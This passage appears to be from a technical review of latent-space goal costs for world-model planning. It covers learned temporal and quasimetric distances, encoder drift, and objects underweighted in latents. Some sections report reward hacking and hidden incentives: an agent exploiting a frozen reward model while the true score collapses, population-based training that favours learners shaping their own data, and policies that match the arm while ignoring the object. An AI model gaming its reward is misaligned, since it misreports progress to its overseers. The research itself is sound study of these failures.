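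The graph cost also has a weakness, because the graph represents the wall only by having no connections across it. You et al. trained the model three times and built three graphs for each version. One of the nine graphs contained two connections through the wall, and its success rate at the farthest goals was 69%, compared with 93% to 98% for the others. Among the 33 pairs whose shortest route used those connections, the agent succeeded in only 16% of attempts. Each connection's length is also a Euclidean latent distance, so warping the latent space can change the routes, and the graph cost does not remove the identifiability problem.

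Cube and Push-T remain difficult even with exact predictions. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube cannot lift it, but the image looks almost the same as one in which it can, so a graph of similar images may place the two states side by side. The graph also gives the same distance in both directions. All the tests used starts and goals from the recordings used to train the world model, so it is unknown how well the cost function works outside those recordings.

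### Changing only the cost in an independent reproduction

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) had reached a similar diagnosis two months earlier. An independent researcher ran this smaller study on a laptop, with 50 attempts per test and one training run for each set of weights. The agreement is still useful because Singh measured both a reproduction of LeWorldModel and the weights its developers released.

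In the reproduction, average latent distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.7 for positions 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 for positions more than 150 units apart. Beyond about 80 units, the planner therefore had almost no information about how far away the goal was, and moving away from a distant goal could lower the cost. Consistent with this, when the goal was 100 steps ahead in the recording, 26 of 37 failed attempts ended farther from the goal than they began. The latents still contained the dot's position, which a linear probe recovered with an R² of 0.99. The predictor was not the obvious cause either, since 75 steps ahead its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

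Singh then tried two other costs with the same encoder and predictor. The first used the probe to turn each latent into a position and measured the distance between positions. The second used a small network trained to predict how many steps separate two frames of a recording. To see how the wall affected each cost, Singh compared pairs of positions on opposite sides of it with pairs in the same room that were the same straight-line distance apart.

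| Planning cost | Cost across the wall, relative to one room | Success, reproduction | Success, original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.96 | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between probed positions | 1.00 | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | 1.24 | 98% | 34% |

The distance between positions ignores the wall, but using it produced most of the improvement in the reproduction. The encoder's distortion of distances therefore reduced success more than the wall did. The rise from 88% to 98% suggests that including the wall also helps, though the difference is only five successes in 50 attempts.

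On the original weights, the learned step count did much worse than the simpler cost. Singh's explanation is that the small network learned from real frames, but a planner applies it to predicted latents. The original predictor's latents differed enough from real ones to raise the network's error by 74%, compared with 3% in the reproduction. But the 34% in the table comes from a second version of the network, which Singh trained on both real and predicted latents, and whose error rose by only 11%. So the mismatch Singh measured cannot be the whole explanation. The retraining used actions from the recordings, while a planner tries thousands of other action sequences and keeps those with the lowest cost, so it may still have found predicted latents for which the network's step count was badly wrong.

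Singh also reports that, across four sets of weights, success on distant goals rose with the quality of latent distance and fell as one-step predictions became more accurate. The published figures support the relation with latent distance but not the one with accuracy, because planning was worst with the weights that had the middle prediction error. Four training runs that also differed in other settings could not establish either relation.

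### Learning distances from recorded steps

Singh's step-counting network is a simple example of a learned temporal distance. Training it requires no positions or rewards, because the label for frames i and j from the same recording is the number of steps between them, j − i.

That label is only an upper limit on the true distance. As Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, write it,

D*(i, j) ≤ j − i

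where D* is the smallest number of steps that leads from one state to the other. The two are equal only if the recorded agent took a shortest route. Regression also tends to predict a typical label instead of the smallest. If the same two states are 5 steps apart in one recording and 25 in another, a network trained on squared error predicts 15, even though the data contain a route of 5. Step regression therefore works best on recordings of fairly direct behaviour, and its distances reflect the skill of whoever collected the data.

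This dependence can corrupt a reward if the data come from the agent that is learning. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) describes training simulated robots, including a four-legged one in a maze, with a thresholded reward. Each attempt ended once the agent's learned distance to the goal fell below ε. The distance was half the average number of steps from one state to the other and back, estimated from the agent's own attempts.

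As an agent improves, it needs fewer steps to reach the goal from any given place, so more places fall within ε of the goal. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues saw the region that counted as the goal expand during training in the maze. For the cup, suppose ε is five steps. If an unskilled arm moves the cup 2 cm in five steps and a skilled one moves it 20 cm, the arm would eventually earn the reward with the cup still 20 cm from its spot. It would also get no practice at the last 20 cm, because each attempt would end at the edge of the region.

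The region grew much less when Venkattaramanujam and colleagues estimated distances from random actions at the end of each attempt, because random behaviour does not improve. Random actions introduce a different bias, since they may rarely lead through a narrow door that a competent agent passes easily. When the researchers measured success by physical distance, both versions learned to reach about the same number of goals. The expansion therefore did not visibly harm learning in these tasks, but it would have inflated any success rate based on the learned distance.

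### Contrastive and quasimetric distances

Contrastive methods replace the step count with a question of probability. Training pairs a state s with a later state from the same recording, usually one not too far ahead, and contrasts it with states from elsewhere in the data. A network that learns to distinguish the two kinds of pair perfectly produces, up to a constant, the score

f(s, g) = log p(g | s) − log p(g)

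Here p(g | s) is the probability of drawing g as the later state after s, and p(g) is the overall probability of drawing g. For a fixed goal, log p(g) is the same for every s, so the score ranks states by how likely the recorded behaviour was to reach the goal soon after visiting them.

Contrastive distances can mislead a planner when the recorded agent often had other aims, because they depend on how likely that agent was to reach the goal as well as how many steps it took. Suppose the probability of drawing a state t steps ahead is proportional to 0.9^t. From state A, the recorded agent reached the goal in two steps, but only one time in ten. From state B, it always reached the goal, in ten steps. The relative probabilities are 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.08 for A and 0.35 for B, so B scores higher, even though an agent that chooses its own actions could reach the goal from A in two steps.

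Euclidean distance also cannot express direction. One push can send a cup off the table, but the arm may be unable to bring it back. A quasimetric is a distance that allows for this. It is never negative, it is zero from a state to itself, and a detour through a third state is never shorter than the distance itself, but d(x, y) may differ from d(y, x). In a world without randomness, the smallest number of steps between states is a quasimetric. Bai and Xiong build their learned distance from two parts:

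d(s, g) = ‖u(s) − u(g)‖ + max_k max(0, v_k(s) − v_k(g))

where u and v are features that a network computes from the latents. The first part is the same in both directions. If v has a single coordinate, equal to 3 at s and 1 at g, the second part adds 2 to the distance from s to g and nothing to the distance back.

The rule about detours lets a quasimetric combine recordings. If one recording goes from A to B in five steps and another goes from B to C in five, the distance from A to C can be at most ten, even if no recording covers the whole trip. Bai and Xiong cite a 2025 method by Vivek Myers and others that adds quasimetric constraints to contrastive learning for this purpose. The same rule also spreads errors. If the network places two points on opposite sides of a wall one step apart, the distance also becomes too short for every trip that this false shortcut would shorten, as happened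 with a bad connection in the graph of You and colleagues.

Training only on pairs from the same recording does not constrain the distance between states that never appear in the same recording, so a network might place them close together by accident. Bai and Xiong therefore add a penalty when states from different recordings are closer than a set margin. They acknowledge that this penalizes some correct distances, because two recordings can pass through the same place.

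### Reachability within a budget

A planner with a limited number of steps may not need an exact distance. It needs to know whether it can reach the goal in time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, train LeWorldModel on this question with an additional loss called RC-aux. A small network R(z, z′, h) estimates the probability that the agent can get from latent z to latent z′ within h steps. Its training label for frames i and j of a recording is

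y = 1 if h ≥ j − i, and 0 otherwise

If two frames are eight steps apart, the label is 0 for a budget of five steps and 1 for a budget of ten. Without the 0 labels for budgets that are too short, the network could do well just by recognizing that two frames came from the same recording. RC-aux also labels states from other recordings as unreachable, and it trains the predictor on several steps at a time instead of one.

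This loss changes the encoder, so it can improve planning even if the planner still uses plain latent distance. The planner can also use R directly by reducing the cost of plans that pass through a state where R is high for the remaining steps. But this reduction applies only if the goal seems reachable within the current plan. If the goal is far beyond that, R should be close to zero for every candidate, leaving the planner with only latent distances to compare. Any improvement must then come from the retrained encoder.

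Li and colleagues compared RC-aux with a version of LeWorldModel that received the same amount of extra training. RC-aux raised success most on Wall, a navigation task with an obstacle, from 53% to 84%. It also raised success from 89% to 98% on TwoRoom, by 4 points on Reacher and by 3 on Cube, but success fell slightly on Push-T. They also compared RC-aux with a version trained by ordinary regression on the step count, using plain latent distance to plan in both cases. RC-aux did better on TwoRoom (93% against 88%) and on Wall (75% against 64%), so training on the budget question seems to shape the encoder more usefully than training on the step count.

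Its labels come from the same recordings, though, and these may not show the shortest route. If the recorded agent took 30 steps to reach a state, the label for a budget of ten steps is 0, even if a direct route takes eight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RC-aux may overestimate the number of steps when the data contain no shorter route. States from other recordings are also labelled unreachable, although the agent may be able to reach many of them.

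### When counting steps makes planning worse

Bai and Xiong found a case where a better estimate of time led to worse plans. On Push-T, their learned distance had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with recorded steps, compared with 0.79 for Euclidean latent distance. But with the same trained model, planning succeeded in 69% of attempts using the learned distance and 86% using Euclidean distance.

The difference arose mostly after the agent had touched the block. With the learned distance, an average of 14 out of 50 attempts failed after contact, compared with 6 with Euclidean distance. Bai and Xiong attribute this to the precise alignment that the last part of the task requires. A distance can put almost all states in the right order and still be too coarse to separate a block at the right angle from one that is slightly off, and this error barely affects a correlation over all pairs. Using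 the learned distance far from the block and Euclidean distance near it gave 78%, still worse than Euclidean distance throughout.

Elsewhere the learned distance did slightly better, reaching 100% on TwoRoom against 97% for the original LeWorldModel. Its one-point lead on Reacher depended on scoring the average distance along a plan as well as the final distance. In a single run that scored only the final state, the learned distance reached 74% and LeWorldModel 86%. Training on step counts still helped slightly on Push-T, where the retrained encoder with Euclidean planning reached 86% against the original model's 84%. The direction of the distance mattered in this training. When Bai and Xiong used a symmetric distance instead of their quasimetric, Euclidean planning on Push-T fell from 85% to 57% in a smaller comparison.

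### How far ahead a planner can rank actions

Planners often make short plans and rely on replanning to reach distant goals. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how distant a goal can be before this stops working. They trained predictors on five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and DINOv2, and tested them on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

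One experiment compared the expert's next five steps at a given moment in a demonstration with 100 random alternatives. The model predicted the outcome of each sequence, which was scored by its smallest cosine distance to a target frame later in the demonstration. The planning range is the farthest tested target for which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences came closer to the target than the expert's. This range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the experts needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. Neither making the predictor 81 times larger nor training it on sequences longer than five steps extended the range.

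They also replaced the learned model with the simulator and scored states by the true distances of the hand and objects from the target, which removed both prediction errors and the latent space. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, it was 40% at twenty steps. So straight-line distance can fail over short plans even when the agent measures it perfectly. Over only five steps, good and bad plans ended at similar distances from a remote target. Detours, where a hand has to move away from its target to get into position, were not the main problem, because the distance fell almost steadily along the expert demonstrations.

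Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that short plans need either nearby targets or a score that measures progress. They did not test a reachability cost, but the TwoRoom results suggest that one can work, since a planner using the graph cost reached goals 75 steps away with 25-step plans. Another option is to use longer imagined sequences. When each sequence extended as far as the target, the model ranked actions reliably for targets at least twenty steps ahead.

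Control tests showed the same pattern. With a single image of the finished task and five-step plans, the robot succeeded in 30% of episodes. Thirty-step plans raised this to 47% with the same amount of computation and to 52% with six times as much. Success rose to 76% when the robot kept to five-step plans but received a new target image five steps ahead each time. Those intermediate images came from an expert performing the same episode, so the method needed someone who could already do the task.

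## Encoders that change while the agent learns

A planner with a frozen encoder can store a goal embedding and reuse it indefinitely. When the encoder is still learning, each update can change the latent of every image, including the goal photograph, an effect called encoder drift. Vectors and rewards that the agent stored before an update may then no longer match those computed with the new encoder.

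### What goes stale after an update

Suppose a latent has two coordinates, which measure how far the cup is from the table's centre, to the right and away from the robot, in units of 10 cm. The goal photograph shows the cup 10 cm to the right, so the goal embedding is (1, 0). An update to the encoder then rotates the latent space by 90 degrees, mapping every (x, y) to (−y, x), and the same photograph now encodes to (0, 1).

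If the agent keeps the old goal vector, it earns its highest reward in the state whose new latent is (1, 0). That state's latent used to be (0, −1), so the agent puts the cup 10 cm from the centre, on the robot's side. The cup is then 14 cm from its target spot, even though its latent distance to the goal is zero.

Encoding the photograph again corrects the goal, but the agent's stored rewards may also need correcting. Agents often train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Suppose the buffer contains an image of the cup 5 cm to the right, with a reward of −0.5. After the update, the image encodes to (0, 0.5) and the goal to (0, 1), so the distance is still 0.5 and the stored reward is correct. If the system re-encodes the image but not the goal, the reward becomes −1.12. Only some updates preserve distances. An update that stretched the axis along which the image and goal differ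 would make the stored reward wrong.

The policy and the value network, which estimates future reward, also learned the old coordinates. With the cup at the centre and the re-encoded goal (0, 1), a policy that has not retrained pushes the cup away from the robot, because (0, 1) used to mean that. The value network's estimates for the same states are also wrong. Since these estimates help set the training targets for earlier steps, the errors can spread back through a whole trajectory.

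*Generative Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates this kind of mismatch, although its latents represent actions, not goals. A policy picks a latent, and a decoder turns it into an action. On a simulated finger-spinning task, performance fell as soon as the decoder changed, most sharply after the third update, unless the policy was reset to its starting distribution after each update. The reset preserves the policy's earlier progress because the updated decoder has absorbed it. A goal-conditioned policy like RIG's has no such decoder, so a reset would erase what it had learned.

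In hierarchical agents, a change in the encoder also makes stored subgoals out of date. A high-level policy sends a vector in the latent space as a subgoal, and a low-level policy earns a latent-distance reward for reaching it. The buffer may record that the subgoal (1, 0) led the robot to a door. After the rotation, (1, 0) leads the robot somewhere else, but the high-level policy still learns from the old record.

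Re-encoding cannot help when an update removes information. If the new encoder outputs (0, 0) for every cup position, every recomputed reward is zero. The old vector (1, 0) still represents where the cup should be, but comparing new images with it requires the old encoder. The designer can restore that encoder if they saved its weights.

### Re-encoding and slow encoders

Keeping goals and observations as images lets the system recompute every latent and reward after an encoder update. However, a million colour images of 82 by 82 pixels take up about 20 gigabytes uncompressed, and the encoder has to process the sampled images again whenever the agent trains on them.

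RIG re-encodes only part of what it stores. The algorithm that Nair and colleagues published stores the images before and after each action, and it re-encodes both and recomputes the reward every time it uses them. But it stores goals as latent vectors. Relabelling replaces half of these with new ones, and the rest may have come from an older encoder. Storing the goal image would fix this for states the robot reached. An imagined goal has no image, so the system would have to decode one from the latent vector before the encoder is updated, and the decoded image might leave out the cup.

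RIG's robots still learned, which suggests that its updates changed the encoder little enough for these errors to be tolerable. The evidence that updating helps is limited. Nair and colleagues compared an encoder trained every 3,000 steps, with no earlier training, to one that was never trained. The updated encoder did much better, but the test did not include a well-trained encoder that stayed frozen.

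A slow encoder reduces the mismatch between the policy and its inputs. The system trains one encoder at full speed and gives the policy latents from a second copy, whose weights move only part of the way towards the first at each update. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, tested this in simulated mazes with a RIG-like agent. A copy that moved 5% of the way each time gave stable results. Using the latest encoder directly was less stable, and moving 1% of the way was too slow. (This follows their description of the settings. Their printed formula has the two weights the other way round.)

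If the main encoder stopped changing, the 5% copy would need about 14 updates to cover half the remaining distance, and the 1% copy about 69. During that time, the policy uses an encoder with less training on newly discovered places. Stored vectors also still go stale with a slow copy, though more gradually. How often the main encoder is trained also affects results. Castanet and colleagues tried three other schedules, including one with less frequent training throughout and one with more frequent training at the start and end, and all three gave worse average results.

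They also measured drift directly, as the average distance that a fixed set of images moves in the latent space from one update to the next. In the cup example, the goal image moves 1.41, which is the distance between the stored vector and its replacement. This distance does not measure how much harm the update did, because if an update only rotates the latent space, re-encoding everything leaves every reward unchanged.

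### Anchoring latents to their old values

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, addressed drift in a hierarchical agent called HESS. Its encoder φ learns from a loss that pulls the latents of consecutive states together and pushes states 50 steps apart to at least a set distance. Because this loss depends only on distances, it is the same after any rotation. HESS therefore adds an anchoring loss:

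L_s = E[λ(s) ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖]

where φ_old is the encoder just before the update and λ(s) sets how firmly the loss holds state s in place. Before each update, HESS ranks the stored examples by how well they satisfy the main loss. The best-fitting 30% get a positive weight and the rest get zero, so the encoder can still learn about new places while familiar ones stay near their old latents.

The clearest test used a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped corridor. Without the anchor, the best subgoal from the start of the corridor lay upwards in the latent space after 250,000 steps and to the right after 650,000, much like the rotation in the cup example. With the anchor, the latents for the start of the corridor hardly moved after 250,000 steps. HESS also beat all the methods it was compared with, but its new exploration strategy may explain some of the improvement, so the comparisons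 that remove the stabilising parts are more informative. Removing them hurt performance more when the robot received an overhead image than when it received its coordinates. The image was only 5 by 5 pixels, far fewer than a robot's camera would produce.

The anchor slows learning if it holds too many states in place. A latent can also have a low loss without containing the information required for the task, so the anchor can preserve a latent that leaves out the cup. And because φ_old is replaced at every update, the encoder has no permanent reference, and changes can still accumulate.

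Encoder drift also interfered with exploration in HESS, which divides the latent space into cells and favours those with few visits. When the encoder changes, the counts mix visits from different versions of the space, and a familiar place can look new because the encoder now maps it to an unvisited cell. Li and colleagues therefore added a second score that favours subgoals from which the robot can make progress.

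The more recent anchoring loss in *VIGOR* (2026) addresses a different problem, the distortion of latents that arises from training on altered images. The world model, value networks and planner all use the same encoder, so a distorted latent can affect many predicted steps. The loss pulls the latent of a heavily altered image towards that of a lightly altered copy of the same frame. It would not preserve an old goal embedding, because an update that rotated both latents together would leave the loss unchanged.

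### Probabilistic subgoals

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, tried to make subgoals stable by smoothing them across similar states. Their method, HLPS, passes the encoder's outputs through a Gaussian process, a model that treats an unknown function as random and expects similar inputs to have similar outputs. The subgoal latents are

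Z = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹F

where F contains the encoder's outputs for several states, C contains the similarity of each pair of states, and σ² is the assumed noise. Take two nearly identical states whose similarities and noise all equal 1. Each then gets the latent (f₁ + f₂)/3. If an update moves one encoder output by 0.3, both latents move by only 0.1.

This damps changes that affect one state more than its neighbours. It would not stop a rotation of the whole space, because rotating every row of F rotates every row of Z in the same way. The evidence that HLPS stays stable is therefore experimental. In a task where the robot has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it, its latents changed little after 5 million steps, while those of HESS and LESSON kept moving. (LESSON is the method on which HESS builds, without the anchor or the exploration strategy.)

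The table gives final success rates when the agent received a reward only for completing the task. In the first three tasks, Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the robot's position.

| Task | HLPS | HESS | LESSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze (corridor) | 93% | 84% | 77% |
| Ant FourRooms (larger maze) | 89% | 82% | 77% |
| Ant Fall (block and chasm) | 79% | 29% | 54% |
| Pushing with a seven-joint arm | 54% | 21% | 1% |

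On Ant Fall, HESS did worse than the simpler method without an anchor. Wang and colleagues blame its visit counts, which still mixed old and new latents. Their tests also used random starting points and goals, whereas HESS was designed for fixed ones.

Another comparison makes it doubtful that stability accounts for most of the gain. In tests without noise, Wang and colleagues gave a hierarchical agent the robot's true coordinates as its subgoal space, which cannot drift. It succeeded in 64% of Ant Maze attempts and 28% of Ant Fall attempts. LESSON reached 89% and 54% even though its latent space shifts during training, and HLPS reached 96% and 74%. HLPS may have outperformed the true coordinates partly because distances in its latent space roughly follow the number of steps between states, which straight-line distances between coordinates do not.

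The exact smoothing calculation requires eight times as much computation when the number of states doubles. Wang and colleagues limited this during training by using three states at a time. While the robot acted, they used an equivalent step-by-step calculation that requires a constant amount of computation per state. HLPS also adds its experience to a replay buffer, and the published algorithm has no step that re-encodes old subgoals, so HLPS depends on the stability it is meant to provide.

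### Frozen encoders and unfamiliar images

Freezing the encoder keeps stored latents from going stale. *TACTIC* (2026), which describes a robot that uses touch and vision to move a body, for example by rolling it over, encodes observations and subgoals with the same frozen encoders and stores the latents and rewards in a fixed dataset. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids a learned goal space by planning in the original subgoal space, while most of the hierarchical methods it is compared with compress subgoals to ten numbers. For a robot with only a camera, however, the original space consists of pixels, which brings back the problems of pixel distance.

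An encoder can still change when only some of its gradients are blocked. In *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a stop-gradient prevents the planner and policies from changing the goal encoder, but the value loss continues to train it. The recordings are fixed, so this encoder can drift without receiving any new kind of image.

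The balance between an encoder's training losses can also shift during training. The encoder in *BeJEPA* (2026), a world model for humanoid movement, learns from predicting the physical results of actions and from predicting longer-term behaviour. The first training signal was typically 2.6 times as strong as the second during the first 5 million transitions, but only a fifth as strong between 30 and 100 million. These ratios don't measure how far any latent moved.

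An encoder can map the same state to a different latent even if its weights stay the same, because the observation of that state can change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changes in how states produce observations as a separate category from changes in dynamics or rewards. For example, if someone knocks the robot's camera sideways, the cup's image and latent change even though the cup has not moved. Re-encoding the old goal photograph does not help because it shows the old view, so the designer has to take a new one.

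The robot can also reach unfamiliar states without any change to the camera, so RIG keeps updating its encoder. If an unfamiliar image happens to be encoded near the goal embedding, freezing the encoder makes that false positive permanent.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) illustrates the danger with a learned reward that was not a latent distance. In one training run, a new agent trained on Atari games against a frozen reward model. The model's reward rose while the actual game score collapsed. Freezing the model prevented drift, but the agent still found situations that the model scored wrongly.

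### Whether an agent can steer its encoder towards easy goals

When the encoder learns from the agent's own images, the agent's behaviour affects its future goals. In RIG, the policy visits some places more than others, so the encoder trains mostly on images of those places. The Gaussian from which RIG draws goals then represents those places well and the rest of the world badly. The policy practises reaching these goals, which takes it back to the same places.

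Castanet and colleagues tested this loop in four mazes and on a simulated arm that started boxed in by walls. They measured success by true position, on test goals spread evenly across the space. RIG's success plateaued in every environment. In one maze, its goals came almost entirely from the stretch before the first U-turn.

Castanet and colleagues compared RIG with two methods that train the encoder more heavily on images it models poorly. One of them, Skew-Fit, weights each image by the inverse of its estimated probability. If two halves of a maze supply 99% and 1% of the images, this weighting ideally gives the halves equal influence. Skew-Fit often got past the point where RIG stopped, but its training was unstable. The other method, their own DRAG, uses a slowly trained network to set the weights and covered more of the space more reliably. All three methods used the same slow encoder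 copy, so the difference came from which images the encoder learned from, not from how fast the policy's latents drifted.

This is good evidence that the data an agent gathers can confine it to easier goals, at least in small simulated environments. It isn't evidence that the agent learned to narrow its goals, because RIG doesn't reward that and a policy that revisits familiar places is enough to produce the loop.

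An agent would learn to steer its encoder in this way only if training rewarded it for the later effects of the data it collects. Suppose a robot keeps its cup still for a week, so the encoder stops representing the cup. The robot can then match any goal photograph by moving only its arm, and it earns more reward. An ordinary policy that maximises reward within one attempt gets no credit for this later reward, because the encoder changes only after the attempt ends.

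Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call this kind of incentive hidden because the behaviour would raise performance but the learning algorithm does not learn it. They showed that changing the algorithm can reveal the incentive. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should always guess zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, which reduces later errors. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent alone did not exploit this effect. When population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, was added, they often did.

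The same could happen with latent goals. If a designer trained many robots in parallel, each with its own encoder, and copied those with the highest latent-distance reward, selection would favour any robot whose data had produced an encoder that made its goals easy to reach. No robot would have to plan this, unlike the agents in theoretical work that deliberately alter their own utility function. Selecting robots by the measured position of the cup would remove the advantage. This remains a prediction, because Krueger and colleagues did not test latent goals and the maze experiments did not select between agents.

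They tested a countermeasure that moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it does not benefit from its own earlier influence. For robots, this would mean training each one with an encoder shaped by other robots' data. The countermeasure worked in their simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender, where learners selected by population-based training still changed their users' interests.

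## Goal images matched with the object out of place

An encoder that never changes gives the agent a fixed reward function, but the agent may still be able to earn most of the reward without moving the cup. The latent may contain nothing about the cup, or it may encode the cup's position in a way that hardly affects the distance. The camera may produce the same image whether the cup is in the right place or the wrong one. The goal photograph also shows things the designer doesn't care about, and the agent may work on matching those.

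### Objects missing from the latent

If the latent does not depend on the cup's position, two end states that differ only in that position earn the same reward. However long it trains, the agent gains no reward by touching the cup, and it usually loses some because the arm has to leave the pose shown in the photograph. The partial collapse on SLIM was an example, but that latent had also lost the robot's disc, which left the planner little to exploit.

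An encoder that leaves out only the cup is more misleading. The agent can still learn to match the arm to the goal image, so the reward rises during training much as it would if the agent were learning the task.

### Objects that count for little

Suppose the encoder does keep the cup. Let a be the arm's distance from its pose in the goal photograph and c the cup's distance from its spot, both in centimetres, and let the squared latent distance be

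d² = a² + 0.01c²

One centimetre of arm error adds 1 to the squared distance, and one centimetre of cup error adds 0.01.

| End state | Arm error | Cup error | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm matched, cup never moved | 0 cm | 5 cm | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cup on its spot, arm slightly off | 1 cm | 0 cm | 1 | 1 |

An agent choosing between these end states leaves the cup 5 cm from its spot. It would make the same choice if the cup were 9 cm away, and the two states would tie at 10 cm.

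Any success threshold above 0.5 counts the untouched, misplaced cup as a success, and a threshold between 0.5 and 1 also rejects the state with the cup on its spot. To reject every cup that is more than 1 cm off, the designer has to lower the threshold to 0.1. The arm must then match its goal pose to within a millimetre, even when the cup is perfectly placed.

Davchev and colleagues set their threshold from demonstrations, using the average latent distance between states five or ten steps apart plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They warn that too long a gap gives the reward too many false positives. This method would work badly with the latent in this example. If the arm moves 1 cm per step while the cup stands still, states five steps apart are at distance 5, and a threshold of 5 accepts a cup half a metre out of place.

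The state in the photograph still has the best possible score, so an agent that could search every plan would put the cup in place. But suppose the arm starts 20 cm from its goal pose and the cup 5 cm from its spot. Matching the arm alone cuts the squared distance from 400.25 to 0.25, which is 99.9% of the possible reduction. To remove the rest, the arm has to go back and push the cup. If that takes the arm 10 cm from its goal pose, the squared distance temporarily rises to about 100. A planner whose plans are too short to include both the push and the return will leave the arm where it is.

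### Measured weights of arm and object

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026), Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues measured this imbalance on nine object tasks from the simulated Meta-World benchmark. They placed the robot's hand and the object independently to compute the cost of each error separately. The cost was 2.6 to 14 times as high when only the hand was off by 5 cm as when only the object was off target by the task's success threshold. A linear probe could locate the object from the same latents, so the encoder had not discarded its position. The bias also appeared with raw pixels and with several other encoders, including V-JEPA 2.

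Agents can match a goal image with the object out of place, probably in large part because the object covers less of the image than the arm does. The raw cost in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), which is typical, averages the squared differences over 256 patch vectors of 1,280 numbers each. If the arm changes 40 patches and the cup changes two, and all the changed patches differ by the same amount, the arm contributes 20 times as much to the cost.

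Sakib and colleagues then let the planner use the simulator's exact physics, which removed prediction errors. The planner solved none of 72 episodes with an object when it aimed at the final goal image. It solved 65 when it used the same cost function but aimed at a frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration. The nearer target gives the object no more weight, but it works because the arm in the demonstration reached its next pose while moving the object, so a planner that copies the arm usually moves the object too.

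The Graph Anchors method finds nearby targets automatically by searching the training recordings for a route to the goal. On Push-T, with goals 150 steps ahead, the original planner succeeded in 5% of attempts and often parked the pusher but left the block behind. Nearby targets alone raised success to 30%. Many of those routes jumped between recordings with similar images, and a typical jump shifted the block by 22 pixels without any recorded push. Sakib and colleagues then penalized jumps more heavily, so that routes mostly followed continuous pushes, and success rose to 71%.

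### LEXA's comparison of cosine and temporal distance

Researchers were concerned about policies that ignore objects before these planners appeared. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) presented LEXA, an agent that explores simulated scenes without task reward. One policy looks for unfamiliar situations, and another practises reaching images from the agent's own experience. Afterwards, a person supplies a goal image. Mendonca and colleagues trained the goal-reaching policy with two different rewards, one based on the cosine distance between latents and one on a learned temporal distance.

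One objection to cosine distance is that it rewards matching the whole image, robot and objects alike. The agent controls the robot directly, so the robot is much easier to match, and training produces policies that ignore the objects. This can happen even when the arm and a cup have equal weight in the latent, because matching the arm gives a quick gain, and moving the cup means giving up part of that gain for a while. Temporal distance puts more weight on objects that are slow to move. If the arm can cross 20 cm in two steps but needs fifteen steps to move the cup 5 cm, the cup accounts for most of the distance.

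The success rates supported this reasoning for scenes with objects, but cosine distance did much better where the robot was alone.

| Domain | Goals | Cosine | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboKitchen | Moving a kettle, cabinets, a light switch and other objects | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| RoboBins | Reaching, and moving one or two blocks | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Quadruped | 12 body poses | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Walker | 12 body poses | 73.1% | 36.7% |

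In RoboBins, cosine distance worked on the simple goals, and most of the gap between it and temporal distance came from the three tasks with two blocks. The kitchen has more objects, and they are harder to see than the blocks. There, the temporal version made progress on four of the six basic tasks, including the small light switch, and solved some goals that combined two of these tasks, such as moving the kettle and opening a cabinet. The cosine version made very little progress.

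The walker and the quadruped have no objects to move, so matching the picture is the whole task. Mendonca and colleagues point out that cosine distance is also available from the start, while the agent has to learn temporal distance. Another likely reason is that an agent can correct a slightly wrong pose in a few steps, so temporal distance barely penalizes the error.

Both versions used the same world model, exploration method and learning algorithm, and the simulator checked the true positions of objects and joints. The difference in success was therefore probably due to the reward. But the comparison reports only success rates, not final cosine distances, so it does not show in how many failed attempts the arm matched the goal image.

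### SCALE and the difference between decoding and distance

In a 2026 study of JEPA latents that introduced a repair called SCALE, Hu and colleagues measured how well latent distance follows the true state of the task. For each of five tasks, they computed the Spearman correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance in the simulator's variables over 1.12 million pairs of images. "Regression" in the table is a control version that trains a small network to read those variables from the latent.

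| Task | LeWorldModel | With SCALE | With regression | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

LeWorldModel's latent space encoded the object despite its low values. On Push-T, a linear probe recovered the block's position with an R² of about 0.96 and the sine and cosine of its angle with an R² of about 0.9. On Cube, it recovered the block's position with an R² of 0.99, although latent distance had no correlation with distance in the task's variables.

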